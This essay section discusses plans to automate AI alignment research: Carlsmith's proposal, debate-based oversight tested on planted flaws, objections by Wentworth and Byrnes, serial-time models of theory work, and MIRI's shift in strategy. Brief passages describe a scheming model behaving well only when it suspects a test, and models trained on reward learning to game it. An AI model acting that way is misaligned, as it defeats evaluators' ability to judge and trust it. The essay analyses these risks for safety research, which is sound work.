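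This explains why research done by AI may be harder to evaluate than human research of the same quality. A researcher reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. With an AI system, the reviewer has weaker evidence of this and has to rely more on the paper itself.

AI can help people with both kinds of evaluation. Scalable oversight, such as debate, mostly helps them judge outputs. Carlsmith expects it to have limits. He doubts, for example, that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, however many debates they heard. But the first automated researchers only need to match human experts, so expert reviewers would be much better placed to judge their work than those workers would be to judge string theory. Researchers can judge the process by studying how a model's behaviour carries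 over from easy tasks to hard ones, or by examining its internals for signs of what it is trying to do.

A scheming model could defeat much of the process-focused evaluation by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. Carlsmith hopes the first systems able to do this research won't scheme, or that developers can detect and prevent scheming. If neither happens, he would still consider using these systems for research whose output people can check thoroughly, though he calls this scary and would first look for another plan.

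### A question with no answer key

In a hypothetical example of the plan, a developer wants to know whether a new argument that its next model is safe contains a serious mistake. Nobody knows the answer, so the developer first tests debate on 400 arguments that it already knows to be sound or flawed. Some are sound, and researchers have planted a subtle mistake in each of the others. For every argument, one copy of a model argues that it is sound and another argues that it is flawed, before judges who don't know which is right.

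Suppose the judges get 280 of the 400 debates right, or 70%. The developer has the answers, so it can study the 120 they got wrong. Perhaps in 80 of these the honest side found the mistake but the dishonest side gave a smoother reply, and in the other 40 neither side could locate the mistake. A rule that makes debaters answer each point directly might help with the first problem. The second is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes could not solve when she tried to fix debate.

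Automated researchers could now search for a better method, much as Anthropic's agents searched for ways to reduce sycophancy. But human judges would slow them down. If each debate takes a judge half an hour, testing 150 methods on 400 arguments would take

150 × 400 × 0.5 = 30,000 hours

which is about fifteen years of full-time work for one person. Carlsmith suggests training AI systems to imitate the human judges. The developer would then have to check that the imitations fall for the same tricks as people do, which is another empirical question that agents could study.

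Suppose that with the best method, the judges are right on 90% of 400 arguments that weren't used in the search. The developer divides the arguments by difficulty and finds that the judges were right on 96% of the easy ones, 91% of the medium ones and 83% of the hard ones. It then uses the method on the safety argument for its next model, and the judges conclude that the argument is sound.

The developer has to extrapolate here, because it has measured how well the method works only on mistakes that researchers knew how to plant, and the new argument might contain a kind that nobody has thought of. The downward trend suggests that accuracy would be below 83% if the new argument is harder than the tests, but the developer can't tell from it how far below. More testing would only partly help. Using a hundred times as many hard arguments, instead of about 133, would reduce the standard error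 of the 83% from about 3 points to about 0.3, but the result would still be an estimate of accuracy on planted mistakes.

Carlsmith replies that people make such predictions all the time. Someone who knows Bob well can be confident that Bob won't stab them, without first handing him a butcher's knife. Engineers also predicted how rockets and nuclear reactors would behave before running them, using an understanding built mostly from experiments. So people can't rule out confidence about a case just because nobody has observed it directly. But people know a lot about how humans like Bob behave around knives, and engineers had theories they could use to work out which differences between a test and the real thing would matter. Alignment researchers don't yet have a comparable theory of when judges can be misled.

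Charlie Griffin describes the same uncertainty more generally in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Griffin asks how much success on measurable goals contributes to goals that are hard to measure, and treats this as one of the disagreements behind the debate over automated alignment.

Carlsmith proposes several tests that would make the final step smaller. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and grade its forecasts of what happened next. They could also build a simulated society, ask AI systems to predict its future, and run the simulation to check the predictions. These tests resemble conceptual work more closely than physics questions do, but they still eventually produce an answer to grade against.

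In a later essay, written while he was working at Anthropic, Carlsmith says that philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be harder to evaluate than forecasting or safety arguments. Researchers can practise on old forecasts or on safety arguments for low-stakes systems, but in ethics they can only observe where opinion settles, not whether that opinion is right. His most pressing example is manipulation. Advanced AI systems will have to judge which ways of influencing people are acceptable, including in situations people don't understand. Developers can't postpone this problem until the rest of alignment is finished, because the AI systems helping them may already be able to manipulate them.

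### How much conceptual work has to come first

The plan would be circular if developers had to solve the conceptual problems before they could build a system to solve them. Carlsmith thinks they probably don't have to, just as they could build an AI physicist without first making much progress in physics. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025), he even suggests that automating conceptual work may mostly require empirical work, such as testing oversight methods and studying how models generalise.

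Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worried about an unintentional "shell game" in Carlsmith's plan over which work gets done before the target system exists and which after. The target system does every kind of thinking that alignment research requires, and Byrnes pointed out that this includes making sure the pieces add up to a workable plan. Yet the essay also suggests that AI systems could be given narrower, short-term tasks to make them safer.

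Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the more demanding version, a system that can make and follow long-term plans and is ready to take over the research completely. He thought this would change little in his analysis. This assumption answers the complaint about definitions but makes the first stage harder. Developers would need a stronger argument that such a system is safe, and Carlsmith accepts that any such argument is partly conceptual. His plan depends on people being able to do the conceptual part largely by themselves, but Bowkis and colleagues expect unnoticed mistakes there.

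### Wentworth's experimentalist

John Wentworth raised the objection about neurotransmitters, that normal science itself depends on conceptual progress. According to some of his sources, the brain takes about one millisecond to reabsorb these chemicals, and according to others, about ten. He thinks the shorter time measures how fast the chemicals drift out of the gap between two nerve cells. The experimenters had assumed that the chemicals leave the gap mainly by being reabsorbed.

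Wentworth imagines a scientist called Emma who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, most of which give ten milliseconds, and concludes that biology is messy and results depend on the method. She never considers that one experiment is measuring something else. Wentworth infers that developers can't produce a good AI scientist mainly through feedback from experiments, unless that training also happens to teach conceptual skill. He also suspects that some of Carlsmith's own examples of good empirical alignment research don't measure what the researchers think they're measuring.

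Carlsmith agrees that scientists need conceptual thinking, but he categorises research by how people evaluate it. If an AI system suggested that the chemicals were drifting away, biologists could probably design an experiment to test this. This is a fair defence of the definition. It also explains why he expects companies to work hard on the problem, since they also want AI systems that are good at biology. Wentworth accepted that this market pressure would exist, but he did not accept that people could check the suggestion so easily.

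The history of the natural latents conjecture supports Wentworth on one important point, because capable people explained away correct test results. An automated researcher that is good at running experiments but poor at questioning them would not be good enough for Carlsmith's first stage.

### Easy and hard to verify

Byrnes thought Carlsmith should have dropped the three categories and talked directly about how easy progress is to verify. He argued that this matters because some people are good at working out the truth from hints and indirect evidence, and others aren't. In geology, the first group could keep collecting evidence for plate tectonics until the second group gave in. Philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree.

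Carlsmith was willing to say that ease of verification is what ultimately matters. He kept his categories to explain where that ease comes from, and he thinks experiments and formal methods are among its most important sources.

Byrnes's version fits the evidence from 2026 better. The proposals in TASTE were empirical but hard to judge, whereas Lean could fully check the proof about natural latents. A developer who followed the label "empirical first" might make two mistakes, letting agents choose which experiments to fund and keeping them away from theorems. Carlsmith's proposal avoids the second mistake because it includes formal methods in the first stage. But choosing between research projects belongs in the second stage, even when the projects are experiments.

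### The insights nobody offers

Wentworth's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper is missing a key idea. The researcher can usually check an idea the system names, but has nothing to check if it replies that the paper looks good. Wentworth says he already gets positive feedback from a model on a theory that rests on a basic confusion, with no mention of the confusion. A developer could train a system to produce insights that people can verify and still not know whether it regularly misses others.

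Another participant suggested more modest standards, such as that the system might only have to raise the problems it knows about, or raise important ones at least nearly as well as human researchers do. Wentworth answered that "hope" was the right word for a plan that relies on an assumption nobody can verify. He added that training models heavily on reward tends to teach them to game it.

Carlsmith replied that the same difficulty exists elsewhere. A company that asks an AI system for better model designs can test the designs it gets, but can't tell which better ones the system failed to suggest. He wanted a reason to expect alignment to be harder than other research, and general pessimism about training didn't provide one. Wentworth roughly agreed. He expects that if current training methods can't produce good conceptual work, they will fail at normal science too. Developers would then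 need different methods, which may bring their own surprises.

This reply shows that missed insights are a general problem, but some do much more harm than others. A company that overlooks a better design ends up with a slower model and can try again, but it may release a dangerous system if it overlooks a flaw in a safety argument. This difference in stakes, which Carlsmith also points out in his essay, makes his comparison with capabilities research less reassuring. Another commenter thought that capabilities research might be easier to automate, because developers can ultimately check it against revenue or chip production and can recover from their failures. Carlsmith basically agreed, and said this was one reason that slowing AI development remained extremely important.

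His plan contains a partial answer to Wentworth. If researchers plant 100 flaws in a set of papers and the system reports 85, they know it misses about 15% of flaws like those. They can also test it on old papers whose mistakes were discovered only after its training data ends. Both tests measure how often the system fails to report a flaw, but only for kinds of mistake that someone has recognised.

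### What 2026 adds

Carlsmith's essay listed sycophancy rates and weak-to-strong generalisation among the alignment problems where researchers can try to make a number go up. Anthropic's agents worked on both in 2026 and greatly improved the scores. These results support his optimism about the easiest kind of research. They are weaker evidence about normal science, because people still made most of the fuzzy judgements.

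The models have had mixed results on the fuzzier parts of normal science, doing poorly on TASTE and better on TasteVal. The first stage has progressed further in formal work, as Lorell's Lean proof showed.

There is much less evidence for the second stage. The weak-to-strong experiment comes closest to providing it, because the agents were improving a way to learn from a flawed judge, which is the kind of research Carlsmith wants to automate. But the agents' best method worked much less well on code than on mathematics, and the researchers could discover this only because they had the answers, which they would not have had for a conceptual question.

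The plan depends on AI agents improving an oversight method that then helps people judge conceptual work of a kind not used to develop it. None of these results shows that happening. Researchers could try a small version now. Agents could develop a method using planted mistakes in mathematics and computer science, and philosophers could then test it on flawed arguments that the agents had never seen. Even if the method worked on those arguments, it might not work on questions about superintelligence. If it failed, developers would have an early warning that the plan's second stage may not work. Carlsmith counts evidence of danger among the most useful things automated research could produce, but the warning would help only if developers were willing to slow down.

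## Doing theory now or leaving it to later systems

Carlsmith would leave most conceptual research until AI systems can be trusted to do it. Wentworth and Lorell are doing it now because they expect human understanding to limit what later systems can contribute. Their disagreement is partly about timing. If AI can soon do a year of a theorist's work in a week, the theorist's next three years of work may save those systems only three weeks. But if AI speeds up theory only a little, or only shortly before somebody builds a dangerous system, those three years could be most of the time available for theory.

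### Ord on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find that they studied the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that better tools would have made the same work easier later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

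Other kinds of work are better done early. Correcting a movement's course is more useful before it has gone far in the wrong direction, and new skills are worth more to someone with a long career ahead. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later labour. He recommended doing more of these kinds of work over the next decade, and more of the research on particular risks in the decades after that.

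Ord's reason for starting some research early is *serial depth*. A theory may need a long succession of insights that extra people can't speed up much, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was less certain of this than of any other factor in the essay. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

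Part of this advice depends on how far away the threat is. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which was then 25 to 35 years away. A researcher who now expects such systems within five years can see much more clearly what they will be like and has much less time to wait. But Ord's remark about better tools is now a stronger reason to delay, because the tools may include an AI system that does the research.

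### Soares on serial time

Nate Soares of MIRI gave serial depth much more weight in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He imagined that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, takes 1,000 person-years. Many people working at once could do 900 of them in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, which can run side by side but can't be shortened by adding people. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody brings AGI forward by two years, there isn't, even if that person also completes the other 900 person-years of work.

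Soares criticised researchers who speed up AI development and justify it by the alignment progress they make along the way. He thought they were mostly gaining work that can be done in parallel and losing time for work that has to be done serially. He counted observing the behaviour of current systems as fairly parallel, and developing a theory of minds or optimisation as much more serial. In the worst case, he said, a field has to wait for a generation that grew up with a half-finished framework and is young enough to replace it. He saw this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

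One commenter replied that putting serial work first makes sense only if people can tell which serial work matters, and that they may have to learn this from the parallel work. Wartime engineering also came up in the discussion, as a case where large numbers of people made rapid progress together. Another participant answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, but that many engineers could help once somebody works out how to approach it even in principle.

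A third commenter doubted that people need a complete theory before AGI. The commenter thought methods that work only on current systems might be enough if those systems help people develop methods for the next ones, and if alignment always stays ahead. The commenter still planned to spend at least a decade working on a complete theory, partly because it sounded like fun.

Soares's model counts years of human thought, which an AI system might get through faster. Running thousands of copies wouldn't be enough by itself. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from Epoch AI, explains that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw research effort or the technology for dividing and combining it. People improving a robot factory have to identify a change, make it and test it, usually several times over, and adding staff can't remove the time this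 takes. An accurate simulator could, by letting them test many changes at once. In theoretical work, a system that quickly finds the absurd consequences of ten rival definitions might help in a similar way.

### When a head start decides the outcome

A small model shows when an early start matters. Suppose a theory needs six years of serial human thought and the deadline is in five years. For three years AI makes no difference, and for the last two it multiplies the speed of conceptual work by k. Measured in years of human thought, the progress by the deadline is

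starting now: 3 + 2k

waiting for AI: 2k

| k | Starting now | Waiting | Who finishes the six years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | Only those who start now |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Only those who start now |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Both |
| 10 | 23 | 20 | Both |

Starting early changes the outcome only if k is at least 1.5 and below 3. If AI helps less than that, both approaches fail, and if it helps more, both succeed. So expecting AI to be poor at theory doesn't by itself justify starting now, because if AI gives no help (k = 1), people who start early still run out of time.

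The same reasoning works for other numbers. If a theory needs S years of human thought, and people have A years before AI can help and B years afterwards, an early start is decisive when

(S − A) / B ≤ k < S / B

This range is A / B wide, so a head start matters over the widest range when AI help comes late and leaves little time to use it. If the help comes six months before the deadline rather than two years before it, the range runs from 3 to 12. If the help comes after one year and people can use it for four, the range runs only from 1.25 to 1.5.

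Nobody has measured k for alignment theory. Pixton estimates a speedup of at most 15% for mathematical research, which would give 5.3 years of progress from an immediate start, too little to finish. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, guesses that using AI as a sparring partner roughly doubles the speed of turning vague alignment concerns into precise questions. At k = 2, only those who start now finish. The two estimates come from different people and cover different work, and models have improved since both were made, but the estimates show that plausible values of k fall on either side of the lower limit.

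The speedup also varies within a single theory. AI has so far helped much more with proofs than with choosing definitions, so a theorist who starts now could concentrate on definitions and leave many of the proofs for later. The theorist could not put off all of them, because people judge a definition partly by the theorems it leads to.

### How the assumptions change the answer

In the model, finishing the theory is enough, but people may also have to recognise that it is right. Suppose they need three years of study before they can judge it, and AI can't shorten that. If they wait until year three to start, they will have at most two years to study it before the deadline. Even if a system that thinks a hundred times faster than people produced the theory in about three weeks, they still wouldn't know in time whether to trust it. An early start can therefore matter even when k is well above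 3. This argument is weaker if AI turns out to be a good teacher, or if machines can check most of what matters.

Early theory could also make later AI more useful. Lorell's models took about a month to prove the natural latents conjecture, after people had spent years arriving at a statement precise enough to prove. Suppose k is 4 for researchers who have precise questions ready and only 2 for those who start with vague ones. The prepared researchers would make eleven years of progress, while those who waited would make four and fail. A reader of MIRI's newsletter wanted agent foundations research to continue so that it would be ready for "a possible AI assisted research window".

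On the other hand, much of the early work may prove useless. If only half of the three years' work survives, starting now gives 1.5 + 2k years of progress, and k has to be at least 2.25. If only a tenth survives, k has to be at least 2.85, and there is almost no range in which starting early matters. Theorists who expect to throw away most of their work therefore have little reason to hurry, although Ord's guess of less than a tenth was for threats that were decades away and may be too pessimistic for a deadline in five years.

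Theorists might also be studying systems that are too simple. A commenter on Soares's note gives the example of image recognition, where people can't interpret the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits but can interpret most of those that larger networks learn from photographs. Someone who studied only the small networks might conclude that such patterns never mean anything. Wentworth and Lorell hope to avoid this problem by looking for facts about abstraction that hold for any mind, but can't yet show that they have found them.

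Finally, the deadline might be later than assumed. Each extra year after AI begins to help adds k years of progress to both approaches. With three such years instead of two, people who start now finish even if AI doesn't speed up their work, and people who wait need k to be only 2. For anyone who expects both approaches to fail, delaying the deadline may be more useful than doing theory.

### Why MIRI moved away from theory

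MIRI had concentrated on agent foundations since 2013. *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that its researchers had become somewhat more inclined to expect AGI before 2035, and that this changed which lines of research could produce useful results in time. MIRI began a new programme that relied more on engineering. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in a 2021 discussion with adamShimi that shorter timelines were the biggest reason for branching out. He said MIRI still thought that conceptual progress was crucial and that more agent foundations work would be useful, but it might not have time to finish the core of that work.

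The new programme didn't go well either. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. They gave up partly because progress was slow. Soares argued that alignment researchers work under a deadline, so if a project is going slowly enough, they should drop it for one with a real chance.

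In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In June 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. That August, Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding.

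In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about AGI, and their median estimate was that it was nine years away. Soares's illustrative 25 years of serial work don't fit into nine. If researchers started immediately and AI made them k times faster in the last two years, they would make 7 + 2k years of progress, so AI would have to make them at least nine times faster for them to finish. A researcher who thought that unlikely could consistently believe that theory is essential, that AI can't do it for them, and that they should spend their own time on something else.

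Timelines were one reason MIRI changed its priorities. Another was that politicians and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected in 2023, which made an agreement look more achievable. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research, including theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

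One reader objected that a pause is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support research it expected humanity to need. Bensinger replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. He still considered the team's existence good on balance. The reader who wanted the theory ready for AI assistance had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team came to think the team would do better away from an organisation that had lost hope in its work.

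### Does cheap experiment crowd out theory?

Some people worry that AI agents will skew alignment research toward questions that experiments can answer, even when other questions matter more. Researchers may favor these questions if an experiment costs a few dollars and gives results overnight.

Researchers had reasons to prefer experiments long before AI agents could run them. adamShimi complained in 2021 that applied alignment research had "completely dwarfed" conceptual research in people, publications and prestige. Applied researchers could use programming and machine learning skills that universities teach, and could publish at the main conferences. Conceptual research almost never appeared at those conferences, and depended on the few newcomers who had struggled through the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, until they understood the research.

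Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, that researchers will spend the time agents save on vaguer and riskier problems. Whether they do depends on how many more experiments they want to run. If a team spends 70 hours a week on experiments and agents cut the human work on each one by nine tenths, the same experiments take 7 hours and the team gains 63 hours for other work. If it runs ten times as many experiments instead, it still spends 70 hours on them and gains no time.

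Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers could now have agents use those extra experiments to investigate questions that used to take too much human effort, such as how a line of work would turn out with more computing power or which details of a method affect its performance. But researchers also have to design the evaluations that agents optimise against, which may use up much of the time they save.

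To settle the matter, someone would have to compare how researchers divided their time before and after they began using agents. Grants give only indirect evidence. In February 2026 the UK government announced that about £27 million would be available through the Alignment Project, a fund led by its AI Security Institute. According to the institute, more than 800 applications came in, and the 60 successful projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. This is a lot of money for the field, given that Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had supported around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

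OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund and says in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. So some funders are deliberately paying for work beyond the problems that are easiest to study. But the totals don't show how much goes to theory, and the support may not last. One of the project's pages, *Our priority research areas*, said applications were expected to reopen in summer 2026, but the front page of *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely that year.

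Africa thinks that as agents take over writing code and running experiments, funders should stop paying for extra people to do those jobs and instead support senior researchers who are good at choosing directions and making vague problems precise. This would use the savings as Wen and colleagues hope, but funders would have to choose to do this, since cheaper experiments alone give them no reason to.

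### How soon AI might match the best researchers

The usual forecasts hardly changed for a long time. The survey Ord used in 2014 gave 2040 as its median date for human-level AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus then gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, and that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The median in the 2023 MIRI poll was much earlier, at about 2032, although one researcher expected to wait 52 years. These forecasts use different definitions and come from different groups, so we can't tell from them exactly how much opinion has changed.

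In March 2026 Africa made more specific predictions about research, based on the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this at about 14.5 hours, which Africa suspected was too high. Depending on how fast the figure grows, Africa's projections for April 2027 range from two and a half days to between 15 and 18 days. In the fastest case, researchers would mostly or entirely be managing AI systems by mid-2027. In the middle case, agents would take on open-ended experimental work lasting about a week, but not a full cycle of research.

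Africa expects judgement to take longer to automate, and predicts that AI will not substantially automate research taste within 18 months (before September 2027). One person Africa heard from disagreed, and thought AI systems' opinions might be as good as people's by the end of 2026, which Africa called highly speculative. Africa also expected AI to automate well-defined mathematics six to twelve months later than experimental machine learning, but the proofs that followed in the autumn make that forecast look too cautious. Africa had warned that a breakthrough in checking claims or in general reasoning could suddenly make the harder conceptual work easier to automate too.

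A theorist deciding whether to start now needs to consider when AI will begin to help with theory, as well as when AGI will arrive. That help might come years before AI becomes dangerous, or only once it already is. If it comes too late to use, waiting doesn't help, and starting early succeeds only if people can finish the theory without AI. MIRI's 2023 median leaves about six years from late 2026, just enough for the six-year theory in the model. A theorist who expects AGI in 2040 could make several false starts and still finish. One who expects it in 2028 needs AI to help a great deal and soon, or needs governments and companies to slow AI development.
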